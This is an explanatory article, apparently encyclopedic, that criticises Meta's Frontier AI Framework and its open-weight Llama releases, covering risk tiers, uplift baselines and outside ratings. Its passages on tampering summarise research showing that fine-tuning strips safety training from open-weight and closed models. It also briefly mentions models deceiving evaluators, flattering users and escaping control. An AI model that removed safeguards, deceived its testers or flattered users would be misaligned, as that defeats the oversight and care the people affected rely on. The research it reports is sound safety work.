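# Criticism of Meta's Frontier AI Framework and its open-weight releases

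## Zuckerberg's 2024 essay and the framework Meta published in 2025

In its Frontier AI Framework, published on 3 February 2025, Meta (2025) set out when it would withhold one of its most advanced AI models and when it would stop developing one. Other AI companies have similar policies, but most of them keep their best models on their own servers, whereas Meta at the time let anyone download its main models, the Llama family. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had defended that practice half a year earlier in his essay "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", arguing that sharing models makes the world safer. Critics thought the framework too permissive, and Meta rewrote it in April 2026.

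### Open weights and closed models

An AI model consists mostly of its weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. Some developers keep the weights private and offer a closed model, which outsiders can use only through an app or a programming interface. The developer can then monitor how people use the model, block particular users, and fix a fault for everyone at once. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, usually under a licence. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, open weights most help people with small budgets. These users can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and run it on their own machines without sending sensitive data to anyone.

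The same freedom lets a malicious user remove a model's safeguards, for instance by fine-tuning it (training the finished model further). The developer also cannot take the weights back. Hosting sites can remove their copies, which stops many casual users, but a determined person can find another copy or may already have one. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a problem that all countries share, because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse them.

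Zuckerberg and Meta call the Llama models "open source". Many programmers dispute that label, and the term "open-weight" avoids the disagreement. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of "open source", objects in *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* that Llama's licence restricts who may use the models and for what. Meta also does not release the training code. *Zuckerberg* (2024), a notice of the essay on the Linux news site LWN, called Llama's open-source status "debatable at best" but granted that Llama was more open than many alternatives.

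### The essay of July 2024

Zuckerberg published the essay on 23 July 2024, the day Meta released Llama 3.1, and began with the history of Linux. The large technology companies had each invested in a closed version of Unix, and few people expected free software to match these versions. Linux won developers over because it was cheap and they could change it. As more developers worked on it, Linux overtook its closed rivals in features and security, and it now underlies most cloud computing and mobile phones. Zuckerberg expected AI to follow the same course. Llama 2 had been a generation behind the best models in 2023, Llama 3 competed with them in 2024, and he predicted that Llama would lead from 2025.

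Zuckerberg listed practical advantages for developers. A company with the weights can fine-tune a model on its own data and keep that data in-house. It does not depend on a supplier who might raise prices, change the model or alter the terms of service. He put the cost of running the largest Llama 3.1 model at about half that of a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

He also said openly that releasing the models served Meta's own interest. Meta had spent years building apps for Apple's phones, subject to Apple's rules and fees, and he did not want a competitor to have similar control over its AI. He argued that a large community of outside developers around Llama would protect Meta from that. He thought giving the models away would do Meta little harm, because its business does not depend on selling access to them and because competition was so fierce that no single model would give it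 a lasting lead. As a precedent, he cited the Open Compute Project, through which Meta shared its server designs and, by his account, saved billions of dollars as suppliers standardised on them.

The essay's argument about safety matters most for the later dispute. Zuckerberg wrote, as quoted by LWN, that "open source AI will be safer than the alternatives", and he based this on a distinction between accidental and intentional harm. Accidental harm is harm that nobody running the system wanted, such as a chatbot giving someone bad medical advice or, in the more distant scenarios that worry some people, a model copying itself or pursuing a goal at humanity's expense. Intentional harm happens when someone uses a model to do damage on purpose. Zuckerberg thought that most worries about AI concerned accidents, and that open models had a clear advantage there because anybody can examine and test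 them. He credited similar outside scrutiny for the security record of open-source software.

On intentional harm, Zuckerberg argued that because models learn from material already on the internet, they should be judged by whether they help a wrongdoer more than a quick web search would. He accepted that this might change, and that individuals might one day use AI to devise entirely new harms. Safety would then depend on the balance of power, he argued. Governments and large institutions have far more computing power than a lone criminal, so they can keep the criminal in check as long as both sides have models of roughly the same generation. Zuckerberg claimed that open release maintains this condition. As an example of the stronger side prevailing, he cited Meta's social networks, where the company's large AI systems catch less sophisticated attackers who run smaller ones.

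Hostile states do not lack resources, and some Americans wanted to close US models to keep them from China. Zuckerberg answered that this would fail, because a model's weights fit on a thumb drive, China is good at espionage, and most technology companies are poorly protected against it. In his view, closed models would leave the best AI to a few big companies and America's adversaries, while universities, start-ups and small businesses went without. As of December 2025, there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of stolen model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, although research suggested that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers.

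Zuckerberg wrote that Meta tested its models for serious dangers and tried to reduce them before release, but he did not say what Meta would do if it could not reduce them.

### The promise made in Seoul

By then, Meta had already promised to answer that question publicly. It wrote the framework because of the voluntary commitments in the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which Meta and fifteen other companies made on 21 May 2024. Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to name thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, explain how the company would keep its models below them, and say what it would do if a model crossed one. In the extreme case, the companies promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. They also agreed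 to explain what part, if any, outsiders would play in assessing the risks and checking that a company followed its framework.

The UK government announced the promises in *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), a press release that included a comment on them from Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs. He talked about Llama 3 and the free safety tools that came with it, and called wider access to the technology essential. Meta published its framework about a week before the French summit.

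### From outcomes to a risk tier

Meta begins from the disaster it wants to prevent and works backwards, whereas most companies with such policies apply stronger safeguards once a model shows a given dangerous ability. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, describes both methods in its *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) and notes that a threshold based on abilities alone can miss how people would use a system. Meta similarly reasons that the same skill in biology or programming can serve good and bad ends, and that abilities change quickly while the outcomes worth preventing stay much the same.

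Meta lists six catastrophic outcomes in two domains. Three belong to cybersecurity:

- an automated break-in to a well-defended company network;
- the automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software before defenders can fix them;
- fraud on a scale that causes widespread economic damage.

The other three concern chemical and biological weapons. Known weapons of medium impact might spread to people with low or moderate skills, high-impact biological weapons might spread to skilled groups, or such groups might develop biological weapons with new properties. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Amazon all covered the automation of AI research as a risk in its own right, while Meta mentioned it only as an ability that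 could help someone make a model more powerful.

To earn a place in the framework, a risk has to meet all four of Meta's criteria:

- Plausible: Meta can trace a chain of causes that leads to the outcome, and can simulate at least one part of it.
- Catastrophic: the harm would be devastating, large in scale and possibly irreversible.
- Net new: nobody can bring about the outcome today with existing tools, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker.
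- Instantaneous or irremediable: the damage follows at once, or nobody has a workable way to prevent it after the event.

The "net new" criterion carries over the baseline from Zuckerberg's essay, since both compare a model with what people can already do without it.

For each outcome, Meta then writes one or more threat scenarios, which describe how someone could use a model to bring the outcome about. There are eight scenarios in all. Each has a set of enabling capabilities, the skills a model would need to carry it out. Meta gives examples of these skills but withholds the detailed steps for security reasons. Its staff first test whether a model has the skills. If the model lacks them, it cannot carry out the scenario, and training continues. If it has them, the staff investigate how much it would actually help an attacker. One method is an uplift study, which compares people who attempt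 a task using the model with a control group using textbooks, the internet and older AI models.

The results place the model in one of three risk tiers.

| Risk tier | Test | Consequence | Access inside Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable at least one threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned form of release | Stop development | A small number of experts |
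| High | The model gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario but does not enable anyone to carry it out | Do not release; reduce the risk to moderate | A core research team |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift | Release, with mitigations that fit the test results | Depends on the release plan |

Much depends on the word "uniquely", which Meta defines to mean that the threat scenario would not occur without this particular model. Critics such as the Center for AI Policy thought this definition was too narrow. In the 2026 version, Meta instead asks whether a model would "substantially contribute".

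A critical rating may be temporary. Meta treats each threat scenario as one necessary step toward a catastrophe, so even if a model can help someone complete that step, a later one may still stop them. When a model appears to meet the critical test, Meta pauses development, tries to reduce the risk to moderate, and runs a new threat-modelling exercise to look for remaining barriers. If it finds one, it adds it to the framework as a new threat scenario and repeats the assessment, which can move the model to the high tier. Meta could then resume development but still would not release the model. If it finds no barrier, development stays paused until Meta has adequate mitigations.

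People at Meta make all of these judgements. The company writes that the science of evaluation cannot yet support a firm numerical measure of uplift, so there is no score at which a model becomes high-risk. Experts, including outsiders "where appropriate", weigh the evidence, and senior decision-makers approve the final assessment of uplift. A leadership team can then approve the model for release, ask for more tests or require further mitigations. For any model below the critical tier, it weighs the expected benefits as well as the risks.

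### One cyber scenario from start to finish

In the first cyber scenario, an AI system attacks a company that has followed the best security advice and installed every software update. The system breaks into the company's network, gains higher privileges, moves from machine to machine, finds the sensitive data and copies it out, all without human help. The purpose might be ransom or the theft of the company's most valuable intellectual property. To qualify, the attack must be much cheaper than hiring criminals on the black market, or quick, or both.

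When Meta plans a new model, its staff first use comparable models, which they call the reference class, to predict what the new one will be able to do. If they expect it to go well beyond anything available, they look for new threats before training begins. Once they have an early version, they test it for the enabling capability, which in this scenario is solving complex "capture the flag" challenges as reliably as a professional. In these challenges, a contestant hacks into a deliberately vulnerable system to retrieve a hidden piece of text.

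Meta was running tests of this sort before it had a framework. In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) gave novices and experts hacking challenges with the largest Llama 3.1 model as an assistant. The model did not raise their completion rates by a statistically significant amount compared with search engines, but success varied so much between participants that the study could have detected only a large effect. The team also had the model attack a Windows machine on its own in a simulated ransomware operation, where it failed to exploit the machine effectively or keep its network access. They had not fine-tuned the model for hacking or built elaborate tools around it, so a committed attacker might have got more out of it. On the 2025 scale, results like these would point to the moderate tier and to release.

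If a stronger model passed the capture-the-flag test, Meta would examine whether it could carry out the whole break-in, giving it tools and supporting software that a real attacker might add. If the model made attackers much more effective but could not complete the operation, Meta would rate it as high and keep it in-house. If it did complete the operation, and the attack would not happen without it, Meta would pause development and look for barriers. For example, its staff might decide that a ransom attack becomes a catastrophe only if the attacker can also destroy the victim's offline backups. They would write up that step as a new threat scenario and test the model on it. If the model failed, it could drop to the high tier.

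Meta released the weights of Llama 4 on 5 April 2025, two months after publishing the framework. In the model card, which appears on Microsoft's page *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct*, Meta reports that it examined whether the model could enable "catastrophic threat scenario outcomes" in cybersecurity. It identified the abilities an attacker would need and tested Llama 4 and rival models for them. Under the framework's rules, the decision to release Llama 4 implies that Meta rated its risk as moderate.

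Meta presented the framework as a way to continue open releases. In the announcement, *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025), the company wrote that "Open sourcing AI is not optional" and called the practice essential to American leadership in technology. In the framework, Meta repeats Zuckerberg's point that open models let outsiders check the company's work, and states that, in line with the procedures it describes, "we intend to continue to openly release models to the ecosystem".

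## What researchers and journalists objected to in 2025

Meta published the framework amid alarm about a Chinese competitor. In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that it said matched ChatGPT at a fraction of the cost. Meta assembled four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it, according to reporting by The Information that Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) relayed in Fortune. The framework, which explained which models Meta would not release, came out a week after that story.

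In *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*, published in Tom's Guide, Jeff Parsons contrasted Meta's new caution with Facebook's old motto, "move fast and break things", and with DeepSeek, which seemed to have very few safeguards. He added that others could build on Meta's Llama 3.2 just as they could on DeepSeek's model.

People who follow AI companies' safety policies were partly relieved. Aidan O'Gara, an AI safety researcher, was very happy to see the framework and thought it a meaningfully stronger commitment than he had expected from Meta. *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025), from the lobbying group Center for AI Policy, called Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release "a refreshing concession" after its long campaign for open-source AI, but pointed out that Meta had already promised such a document in Seoul. Zach Stein-Perlman,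 who tracks AI developers' safety practices, understood Meta to be saying that it would not release a dangerous model's weights, and that if it offered such a model through its own servers, it would make the safeguards reasonably hard to get around.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, said he would not give Meta the benefit of the doubt. But he preferred a bad policy to none, because people can argue about a published one, and he was pleasantly surprised that Meta meant to test each model in the form it planned to release. He overstated some of his complaints. The framework has a section on governance, which describes how Meta plans, tests and approves a model, although he wrote that it had none. He was right that Meta set no special procedure for loosening the rules later.

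### Risks and models outside the framework

The Center for AI Policy objected that Meta considered only misuse, even though experts expected AI agents, which act with little supervision, to be a major trend of 2025. Mowshowitz objected that Meta's framework did not cover radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale persuasion, or automated AI research as a danger in its own right.

The framework's wording supports these objections. All six catastrophic outcomes concern cybersecurity or chemical and biological weapons, and the threat scenarios describe people using a model to do harm. None describes a model that escapes its developer's control. Meta does mention deception, but as something that could make test results unreliable.

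In its defence, Meta says it wanted to concentrate on the most urgent outcomes rather than spread its efforts over "a wide range of theoretical risks". It adds that the framework is only one part of its risk management and that it may add outcomes later. On loss of control, Meta has some support from Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), whose *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* is a set of guidelines for the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI. They left loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they knew of no substantial evidence that releasing the weights makes it worse. But Meta also uses its framework to decide whether to go on developing a model, and a model that resists control could be dangerous before anyone releases it.

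The framework applies only to the most advanced models, which Meta defines in two ways. In the introduction, they "match or exceed" the abilities of the best existing models, while in the appendix they "exceed" them. A model that only matches the best existing models is therefore covered by the introduction's definition but not the appendix's. This could have mattered for Llama 4, which fell short of expectations according to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), although Meta did test it for catastrophic outcomes. Tse and colleagues also limit their guidelines to the most advanced models, to avoid burdening smaller open projects, but they include models that only approach the frontier.

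### How hard the thresholds are to reach

The Center for AI Policy asked what "uniquely enable" would mean if another model or a small group of human experts could do the same job. Under Meta's definition, a rival model that served the attacker equally well would keep Meta's own model out of the critical tier. The case of the experts is less clear, because Meta's biological scenarios specify how skilled the attackers are, and amateurs may not be able to make a weapon that experts can.

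Significant uplift is enough for Meta to withhold a model. Mowshowitz thought this standard was reasonable if Meta meant it, but could not reconcile it with the emphasis on unique dangers elsewhere in the document. O'Gara suspected there was no real difference between the high and critical tiers.

There is a gap between the definitions of the high and critical tiers. A model that enables a threat scenario is too capable for the high tier, but if a competitor's model enables the same scenario, it is not unique enough for the critical tier. If Meta counts the competitor's model among the resources attackers already have, the new model adds little, so it falls in the moderate tier and can be released. Mowshowitz worried that Meta could point to a danger in a competitor's closed model to justify releasing a similar model openly. Meta's definition of uplift doesn't rule this out, because it refers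 to "existing AI models" without distinguishing open from closed ones.

The Center for AI Policy also noted that Meta first checks whether a model has *all* the enabling capabilities for a scenario. A model that helped with only one important step might therefore never reach the later tests. The tier table is more cautious, because it places a model in the high tier if it greatly improves performance on "key capabilities or tasks". But Meta can only apply that rule if its staff measure the improvement, and they may decide after the first check that they don't need to.

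Stein-Perlman mainly objected that a critical rating depends on the "proposed deployment context", the form of release Meta has planned. He thought Meta could always avoid stopping development by planning a narrower release, or by pointing to safeguards so strict that they would make the model much less useful. The framework allows this, since it lists use inside Meta's own products and release to a few trusted partners as alternatives to full release. The loophole weakens the promise to stop development much more than the promise about open weights, because Meta would be using it to keep the weights in-house.

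The lack of numbers is a fair complaint about the whole industry. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI and found that none included a way to estimate the probability of a disaster. They argue that a developer should publish an estimate, even a rough one, and then improve it, as NASA does with its estimates of catastrophic failure. Meta considers current tests too weak to support a fixed score, but it does give one figure in a cyber scenario, where the software flaws would take a team of human experts at least a month to find. Stein-Perlman thought Meta set a very high bar for the cyber outcomes.

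### A baseline that rises with each release

Stein-Perlman pointed out that the control group in Meta's uplift studies can use existing AI models, which would let Meta release a dangerous model if an equally dangerous one was already available. Meta's own releases can also raise the baseline that later models are compared against.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of novices can complete a dangerous laboratory task with textbooks and the internet, 20% can with an AI model, and 30% can with a later model. Suppose also that Meta's experts consider a gain of 15 percentage points significant.

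| Resources | Success rate (invented) | Gain over what was available before | Gain over textbooks and internet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and internet | 10% | – | – |
| First model | 20% | 10 points | 10 points |
| Second model | 30% | 10 points | 20 points |

Meta releases the first model because 10 points is below the limit. That model then counts as an existing resource, so the control group for the second model can use it and scores 20%. The second model also adds only 10 points, so Meta releases it too, and the success rate has tripled from 10% to 30% without anyone deciding that this is acceptable. If Meta had kept the original baseline, the second model would have shown a gain of 20 points and Meta would not have released it.

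The "net new" criterion could have a similar effect. Meta says it may remove outcomes that no longer meet its criteria. Read literally, this would let the company drop an outcome once some available model had made it achievable.

It is still reasonable to ask how much danger a model adds, which researchers call its marginal risk. If a model gives attackers nothing they don't already have, withholding it hurts honest users and protects nobody. Zuckerberg considered marginal risk in 2024 when he compared models with a web search. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends assessing it for dangers that exist without AI, such as cyberattacks, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, takes a similar view in its *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025).

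The harder question is whether the baseline for measuring marginal risk should include earlier AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that each model can look safe enough next to the last one while the total risk grows until it is unacceptable. The paper asks developers to state which baseline they use. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) goes further and rejects comparison with every available model, because some widely shared models already lack adequate safeguards.

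Defenders of open release can reply that keeping Llama private achieves little if an attacker can download a comparable model from DeepSeek. The available test results somewhat support this argument. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts OpenAI's August 2025 tests of its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which included questions about the practical know-how needed for dangerous biology. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K2 did about as well.

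Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined this reply in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*. They consider marginal risk a sensible idea in general but think a competitor's model makes a poor baseline. For misuse, the total risk stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold. An attacker might, for example, use a famous model without realising that a more obscure one would be more helpful. The researchers also warn of a race to the bottom, in which the least careful developer sets the standard for everyone.

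They also object that a company cannot easily tell how capable a competitor's model is or how well it is protected. This applies mostly to closed models. Meta could download and test DeepSeek's weights, so it would have better evidence for a comparison with R1 than with a closed model from OpenAI.

### A decision Meta cannot take back

Releasing the weights makes any mistake in these judgements permanent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same for gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading more than three million times a month.

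After an open-weight release, the developer also can no longer monitor or block users. Tse and colleagues add that the need for skill is less of a barrier than it seems, because a professional team can remove a model's safeguards and publish the modified model for everyone else. They conclude that developers may need to set lower danger thresholds for open-weight models than for closed ones. Meta's framework uses the same tiers for both, though its staff are supposed to consider how a model will be released when they test it.

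Most of the mitigations Meta gives as examples would not remain effective after an open release. The examples are fine-tuning, misuse filters, screening of users by location and against sanctions lists, and staged release. Filters and user screening work only while Meta runs the model, and others can undo its fine-tuning. Staged release can still help because it gives defenders time to prepare.

Meta's strongest answer is that the rule against releasing high-tier models applies while the weights are still private. This also addresses Mowshowitz's question about what would happen if a barrier that had kept a model from a critical rating later disappeared. Such a model would still be rated high, so Meta would not be allowed to release it. His worry applies better to moderate models. Meta tests these with the tools and supporting software an attacker might use today, but attackers could later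 use the released weights with better tools.

### How long safeguards last

Under its framework, Meta can release a model in the high-risk tier once mitigations reduce its risk to moderate. Releasing an open-weight model on this basis is safe only if the mitigations last, and research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that most do not.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, including five that other researchers had hardened. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with 40 settings for each kind. To exclude tampering that simply broke the model, they counted only settings that lowered its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by at most 10%. An automated grader then rated the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for answers that were more compliant, specific and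 convincing. Under the most effective tampering, every model scored above 0.74, including the hardened ones.

These 21 models were small, with at most 8 billion parameters, though the team also tested models with 32 and 70 billion. The score measures whether a model has stopped refusing, not whether its answers would help someone build a weapon. A weak model without safeguards may still belong in Meta's moderate tier, but refusal training is a poor reason to move a strong model there.

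The best defences against hostile fine-tuning hold for only several hundred training steps when other teams attack them, according to Casper and colleagues, although developers of new defences often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. Casper and colleagues see more promise in removing dangerous material from the training data. In one study, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training and greatly reduced a model's knowledge of biological threats. Some filtered models resisted thousands of steps of fine-tuning, though even that many steps may take an attacker only minutes and cost only tens of dollars. The filter also discarded many harmless documents, and the model could still answer dangerous questions if someone gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. A version of filtering tried on gpt-oss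 was ineffective.

A developer can also tamper with its own model before release to see how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and reported that the altered versions stayed below its threshold for high capability, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test. This kind of test suits Meta's framework because it measures what an attacker could do with the weights, without assuming that the safeguards will last.

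*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that fine-tuning can remove the safeguards of closed models too. Many companies let customers fine-tune closed models through a programming interface, and researchers removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo this way for less than $0.20. Restricting open weights therefore leaves part of the problem unsolved. However, a company that runs such a service can inspect the training data, close an account or withdraw the service, while Meta can do none of these once someone has downloaded Llama.

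### Inspection and defence

The tampering research supports Meta's point that outsiders can check open models, since Hossain and colleagues needed the weights for their tests. Casper and colleagues also credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Mowshowitz replied that this scrutiny comes after a model is released, so finding a serious danger can no longer stop the release.

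Open weights also help defenders. A hospital or a small security firm can run a model on its own machines to look for flaws in its software. Tse and colleagues count this as a real safety benefit, but say it lowers the overall risk only if defenders adapt faster than models improve and spread to attackers.

They recommend releasing risky models in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Z.AI first had selected security partners test the model under controlled conditions. It then widened access and offered the model through a programming interface, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. This let outsiders examine the model while the company could still change its mind.

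## How raters scored Meta, and who checks its compliance

Two nonprofits have scored Meta's safety work. SaferAI rates what companies promise in their safety frameworks. The Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, also grades how companies behave. Meta did fairly well in SaferAI's ratings and poorly in the institute's. Both groups relied mainly on public information, so neither could establish whether Meta follows its own framework.

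### SaferAI's marks for the document

In July 2025 SaferAI gave Meta's framework 22%, behind Anthropic's (35%) and OpenAI's (33%) and just ahead of Google DeepMind's (20%). The percentage measures how fully a company describes good risk management. SaferAI compares each framework with 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a company gets 0% if it does not mention the subject, 10% for only acknowledging it, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, and 100% for an exemplary approach. A firm promise earns more than a statement that the company "may" do something. SaferAI then averages the marks, giving more weight to the criteria it considers more important.

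*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) sets out SaferAI's method and applies it to twelve companies. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Meta came fourth with 21%, although an appendix gives 22%. G42, an Emirati company, came third, and the researchers disclose that SaferAI had helped it write its framework. They calculated that a company adopting the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would score just over 50%, so an unrealistic standard does not fully explain the low scores.

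Each of the four parts counts for a quarter of the total:

| Part of the rating | Meta | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 23% | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 27% | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Risk treatment | 20% | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Risk governance | 15% | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |

Meta earned its best marks for starting with the disasters it wants to prevent and working out how they could happen. It got 75% for naming those outcomes, more than any other company. It also came first on risk modelling, because only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios or chains of causes. Stelling and colleagues called Meta's commitment to halt development "highly commendable" because Meta also describes how it would reach that decision, but they gave the commitment only 50% because of the "uniquely enable" test.

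Governance was Meta's weakest area, and only Google DeepMind, Magic and Cohere scored lower on it. Meta got 0% for internal audit and 10% for external audit. It got 25% for having a leadership team that makes the decisions, while G42 got 90% for a standing board whose members it lists by job title. The researchers also marked Meta down for leaving loss of control out of its framework.

Whether a company releases its models' weights hardly affects these scores. None of the 65 criteria covers it, and a few suit closed models better. For example, Meta got 50% for planning to observe its models in use and revise the framework accordingly, but it cannot observe downloaded models. It also got some credit for promising to test its safeguards under attack, although Stelling and colleagues note that it promises this only for models it is not considering for external release. Models with published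 weights seem to need this testing more, because attackers can work on them for as long as they like.

The researchers acknowledge a larger limitation, which is that they check whether a company describes a process, not whether the process is any good. A company can score well for setting thresholds even if they are too high to catch a dangerous model. The main complaint about Meta's framework in 2025 was that its thresholds were too high, so a respectable score from SaferAI does little to answer it. The method could also underrate Meta, since a company with careful staff but a thin public document would score badly.

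### How Meta came first on risk identification

In July 2025, SaferAI gave Meta 33% on risk identification, the highest of five companies, but only 13% on its handling of known risks. The 13% combines a score of 25% for covering the risks that researchers have described and 0% for justifying the ones it left out.

The weights in the Future of Life Institute's published score sheet explain this. Known risks count for 40% of the result, the search for unknown risks for 20%, and risk modelling for 40%. The table compares Meta with Anthropic, which came second.

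| Component | Weight | Meta's mark | Meta's points | Anthropic's mark | Anthropic's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known risks | 40% | 12.5% | 5.0 | 30% | 12.0 |
| Unknown risks | 20% | 0% | 0.0 | 0% | 0.0 |
| Risk modelling | 40% | 69% | 27.6 | 41% | 16.4 |
| Total | | | 32.6 | | 28.4 |

Meta's score of 12.5%, which the sheet rounds to 13%, is the average of 25% and 0%. Almost all of its points come from risk modelling, where it got 90% for publishing its threat scenarios. Meta therefore led because it had studied a few dangers more thoroughly than its rivals had studied their longer lists.

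The result does not depend much on the weights. Both companies scored zero for unknown risks, so only the relative weight of the other two components matters. Anthropic would overtake Meta only if known risks counted for more than 1.6 times as much as risk modelling. Someone who thinks the worst danger is the one a company never considers might well choose such a weighting.

The scores are less stable. In the later paper, Meta's score for risk identification fell to 23%, although its framework had not changed, and OpenAI took first place. SaferAI had become stricter about risk modelling, cutting Meta's score for publishing threat scenarios from 90% to 50% and its score for having outsiders validate them from 50% to 25%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and publish their reasons so that readers can disagree. A ten-point drop for an unchanged document suggests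 that a gap of one or two points, such as the one between Meta and Google DeepMind, means very little.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The institute's AI Safety Index covers much more than frameworks. Its staff collect evidence on each company, including model cards, benchmark results, news reports and answers to a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts then grades each company from A+ to F in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The institute averages the experts' grades in each area, then averages the six areas.

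| Edition | Meta's overall grade | Grade for its safety framework | Overall place |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | F | Meta had not yet published one | – |
| Summer 2025 | D (1.06) | D+ (1.50) | 5th of 7 |
| Winter 2025 | D (1.10) | D+ (1.62) | 6th of 8 |

The framework explains part of Meta's rise from an F in December 2024 to a D in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). Meta averaged 1.06 on a scale where an A is 4.0 and a D is 1.0. A zero for the framework would have lowered that average to about 0.81, a D minus. But the institute also changed its indicators and panel between the two editions, so they are not strictly comparable.

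The summer panel liked Meta's provisions for monitoring and threat modelling. Its main criticism, which applied to every company, was that the frameworks covered too few risks. The panel also found that no company had defined a trigger for a pause that outsiders could verify.

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), reviewers credited Meta with being the only company to base its thresholds on outcomes. They thought Meta set the trigger for mitigation too high and left it unclear who had authority to decide. They also called the procedure for halting development undefined, which seems to conflict with SaferAI's praise for it. Both assessments have some basis, because Meta describes the steps it would take after a critical rating but does not say which executives would take them or who could overrule them.

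Meta's other grades in the winter edition show why it did worse here than with SaferAI. It got an F for existential safety and a D minus for information sharing, the lowest of the eight companies. Reviewers cited its leaders' public dismissal of existential risks and its lobbying against AI laws, including the EU's AI Act and New York's RAISE Act. Google DeepMind, which SaferAI placed just below Meta, got a C overall. AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, also considers conduct and gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, according to Stelling and colleagues.

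Open weights counted both for and against Meta. In summer, the panel criticised Meta, Zhipu AI (now Z.AI) and DeepSeek for releasing weights that malicious users can fine-tune, but acknowledged that people who run a model themselves get the most privacy. Under existential safety, the institute counts releasing weights as support for outside research, although two winter reviewers doubted that this benefit outweighs the harm. The institute advised Meta to take "a more cautious stance toward releasing model weights".

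The panel gave no separate grade for open weights, so nobody can calculate their exact effect, but they do not appear to be the main reason for the D. The summer criticism of open weights fell under current harms, Meta's best area, at 1.65. Raising that grade by a full letter would have brought Meta's overall score to about 1.22, still a D.

### How much weight the grades can bear

The Future of Life Institute warns that it cannot verify what companies report, and that a company may get a poor grade because it keeps sound practices secret. Meta did not answer the questionnaire for either 2025 edition. Reviewers choose their own weights within each area, and not all of them grade every area. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell how much the reviewers disagreed.

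The institute also campaigns on AI, and in October 2025 it issued a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely. The winter index then included endorsing the statement as one of its ten indicators for information sharing, and answering the institute's own questionnaire as another. A company can therefore lose marks for disagreeing with the institute's politics. Some reviewers also have strong public positions. Sneha Revanur runs a group that advocates AI regulation, and David Krueger works on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI. The institute says it chose panellists for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

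This bias could affect a close ranking, but it does not explain Meta's grade. Without the information sharing score, Meta's winter average would rise only from 1.10 to about 1.15, which is still a D.

The two ratings are also not fully independent. The summer panel used SaferAI's analysis as its evidence on frameworks, and the winter panel used SaferAI's indicators. Their criticisms of Meta's governance therefore rest partly on the same reading of the same document.

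### Who checks Meta

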